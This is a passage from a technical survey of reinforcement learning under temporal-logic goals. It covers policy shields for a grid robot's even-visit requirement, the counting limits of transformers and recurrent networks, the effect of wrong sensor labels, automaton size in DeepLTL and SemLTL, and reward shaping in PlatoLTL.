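$$\mu'(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent must never take } a,\\ \mu(a)-g\,n & \text{if it must stop after a while},\\ \mu(a)+g\,m & \text{if it must keep choosing from a group with } a.\end{cases}$$

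Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in this state, and $m$ is the number of opportunities it has missed since it last chose from the group. The number $g$ sets the strength of the correction, and the user can change it during a run. The shield replaces negative weights with 0, drops very small ones, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot's trained policy takes the direct route from B with probability 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.2, regardless of the step number. Like every memoryless policy there, it fails the even-visit requirement. Taking the direct route at an even step or the detour at an odd step leads to an odd visit, so the shield can treat these two choices as actions that must eventually stop. With $g=0.1$, the first choice's weight reaches 0 after eight uses and the second's after two. The robot therefore makes at most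 ten odd visits, and all later visits are at even steps.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy meets the requirement from every state where this is possible. Using the shield requires knowing which transitions can occur, but not their probabilities. No shield can help on the slippery floor, where the robot sometimes slides into the detour, because no policy meets the requirement there.

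A weak enough correction provably barely changes the start of a run, so a policy trained on discounted reward loses almost nothing. For average reward, the proof requires stronger assumptions about the environment.

The main experiment used 383 random grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide. The robot's policy was trained for average reward, and the shield had to make the robot visit certain cells infinitely often. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited these cells much more often than a robot with random changes to its policy, while earning a similar average reward. Raising $g$ increased visits but lowered reward, especially when the rewards were far from the required cells.

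This is only a partial test of the theory. In these grids, a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability already visits the required cells infinitely often with probability 1, so the shield only made those visits more frequent. The even-visit requirement would be a harder test, because random changes to the policy lead to infinitely many odd visits. In a second experiment, a policy trained to land a simulated spacecraft safely anywhere also had to land it on a pad. Anand and colleagues provide recordings but no success rates.

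### Could a network count by itself?

In all these systems, an automaton stores information about the past for the policy. A network that takes the entire history as input might not need an automaton, depending on its design.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their result needs the following assumptions:

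- attention is "hard", so each position takes information from exactly one other position at a time;
- a position can look only at earlier positions, or only at later ones, and never at itself;
- the network has no position embeddings, which would tell it where in the sequence each item stands;
- the network is fixed, but the finite input can be arbitrarily long.

Such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are also the ones that LTL can express on finite traces. They therefore cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long input has an even number of steps. The proof can translate LTL into transformers because an attention step can find the nearest earlier position that meets some condition, which is enough to compute the operator "since". It can translate transformers back into LTL because LTL can describe every attention step.

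An agent may not need this ability to pursue a goal. To take the detour once and then always go direct, the robot only has to know whether it has ever been in C, which is a star-free condition. But suppose the door of its home opens after a random number of steps on each round, and the robot must leave at an even step. If every step with the door shut looks the same, the robot has to count those steps modulo two.

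Position embeddings act as a clock. Yang and colleagues show that, when the embeddings are sine waves of rational frequency, the transformers recognise exactly the same languages as the temporal logic with added clocks described earlier. These transformers can check for a visit at every even step, but still cannot tell whether the number of visits is even.

Real transformers use soft attention, which mixes information from many positions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Yang and colleagues cite a soft-attention transformer that Chiang and Cholak built in 2022, which can compute whether the number of ones in its input is even. They also cite 2020 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn this task.

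A transformer that writes intermediate results can do more. For example, it can count steps modulo two by alternating between two marks, because each new mark depends only on the last one.

A recurrent network carries a state from one step to the next, and a single number is enough to count visits. Let $h$ be 0 after an even number of visits and 1 after an odd number, and let $p$ be 1 if the robot is at the station now and 0 otherwise. The update is

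$$h'=\max(0,\,h+p)-2\max(0,\,h+p-1).$$

If $h$ and $p$ are both 1, the result is $2-2=0$. If just one of them is 1, the result is 1. Two standard network units can compute this, and the method works for inputs of any length if the arithmetic is exact. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

### Wrong labels

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. The effect of a mistake depends on what the automaton counts.

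The even-visit automaton changes state at every step regardless of the labels, so a single wrong label gives one transition the wrong priority but doesn't change whether the run is accepted. But if the sensor has the same small probability of reporting a false visit at every step, false odd visits recur forever and the automaton rejects the run with probability 1. With the limit-deterministic version, a single false odd visit after the commitment causes failure.

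If the automaton counts visits, one missed visit reverses the count until the next mistake. Suppose the sensor misses each visit independently with probability $q$. After $n$ visits, the automaton is in the right state with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2q)^n}{2}.$$

For $q=0.01$ and $n=100$, this is only 57%. Abate and colleagues and *PlatoLTL* both leave unknown or learned labels to future work.

### Large automata

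DeepLTL builds the whole automaton and lists its paths before the agent acts, while SemLTL builds only the states that the agent reaches. The table shows five groups of tasks from Abate and colleagues' experiments. "Timeout" means that DeepLTL did not choose its first action within 600 seconds.

| Tasks | Automaton states, on average | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
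| simple finite tasks, letter grid | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| different zones to avoid at each stage | 83 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
| different letters to avoid at each stage | 233 | timeout | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| one zone to avoid throughout | 1,162 | timeout | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| endless reactions to triggers, letter grid | 38 | timeout | 3.06 visits | 7.1 |

The last row gives the number of visits to accepting states, and the other rows give success rates. DeepLTL handled 83 states in the second row but timed out with 38 in the last, because the number of paths matters more than the number of states. The even-visit automaton has at most a few states, so its size is not a problem.

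### Rare rewards

Rare rewards can prevent learning. In the hardest environment of *PlatoLTL*, a robot arm must pick up the right cube and bring it to a given position and orientation. Without extra guidance, success rates on these tasks were close to zero.

*PlatoLTL* adds a reward for progress, based on the designer's rough measures of how near each label is to becoming true, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube. It uses these measures to compute a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the start state. This total is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

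The order of subgoals also matters. If the arm moves toward the cube and the target position at the same time, it hovers between them. The designer can mark "holding the cube" as a condition that persists, so that the extra reward guides the arm to grasp the cube first. This guidance raised success rates on the arm's tasks to between 75.7% and 97.1% but made little or no difference in two simpler environments.

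The obvious measure for the even-visit requirement, the distance to the station, would help the robot find the station but not learn when to arrive.
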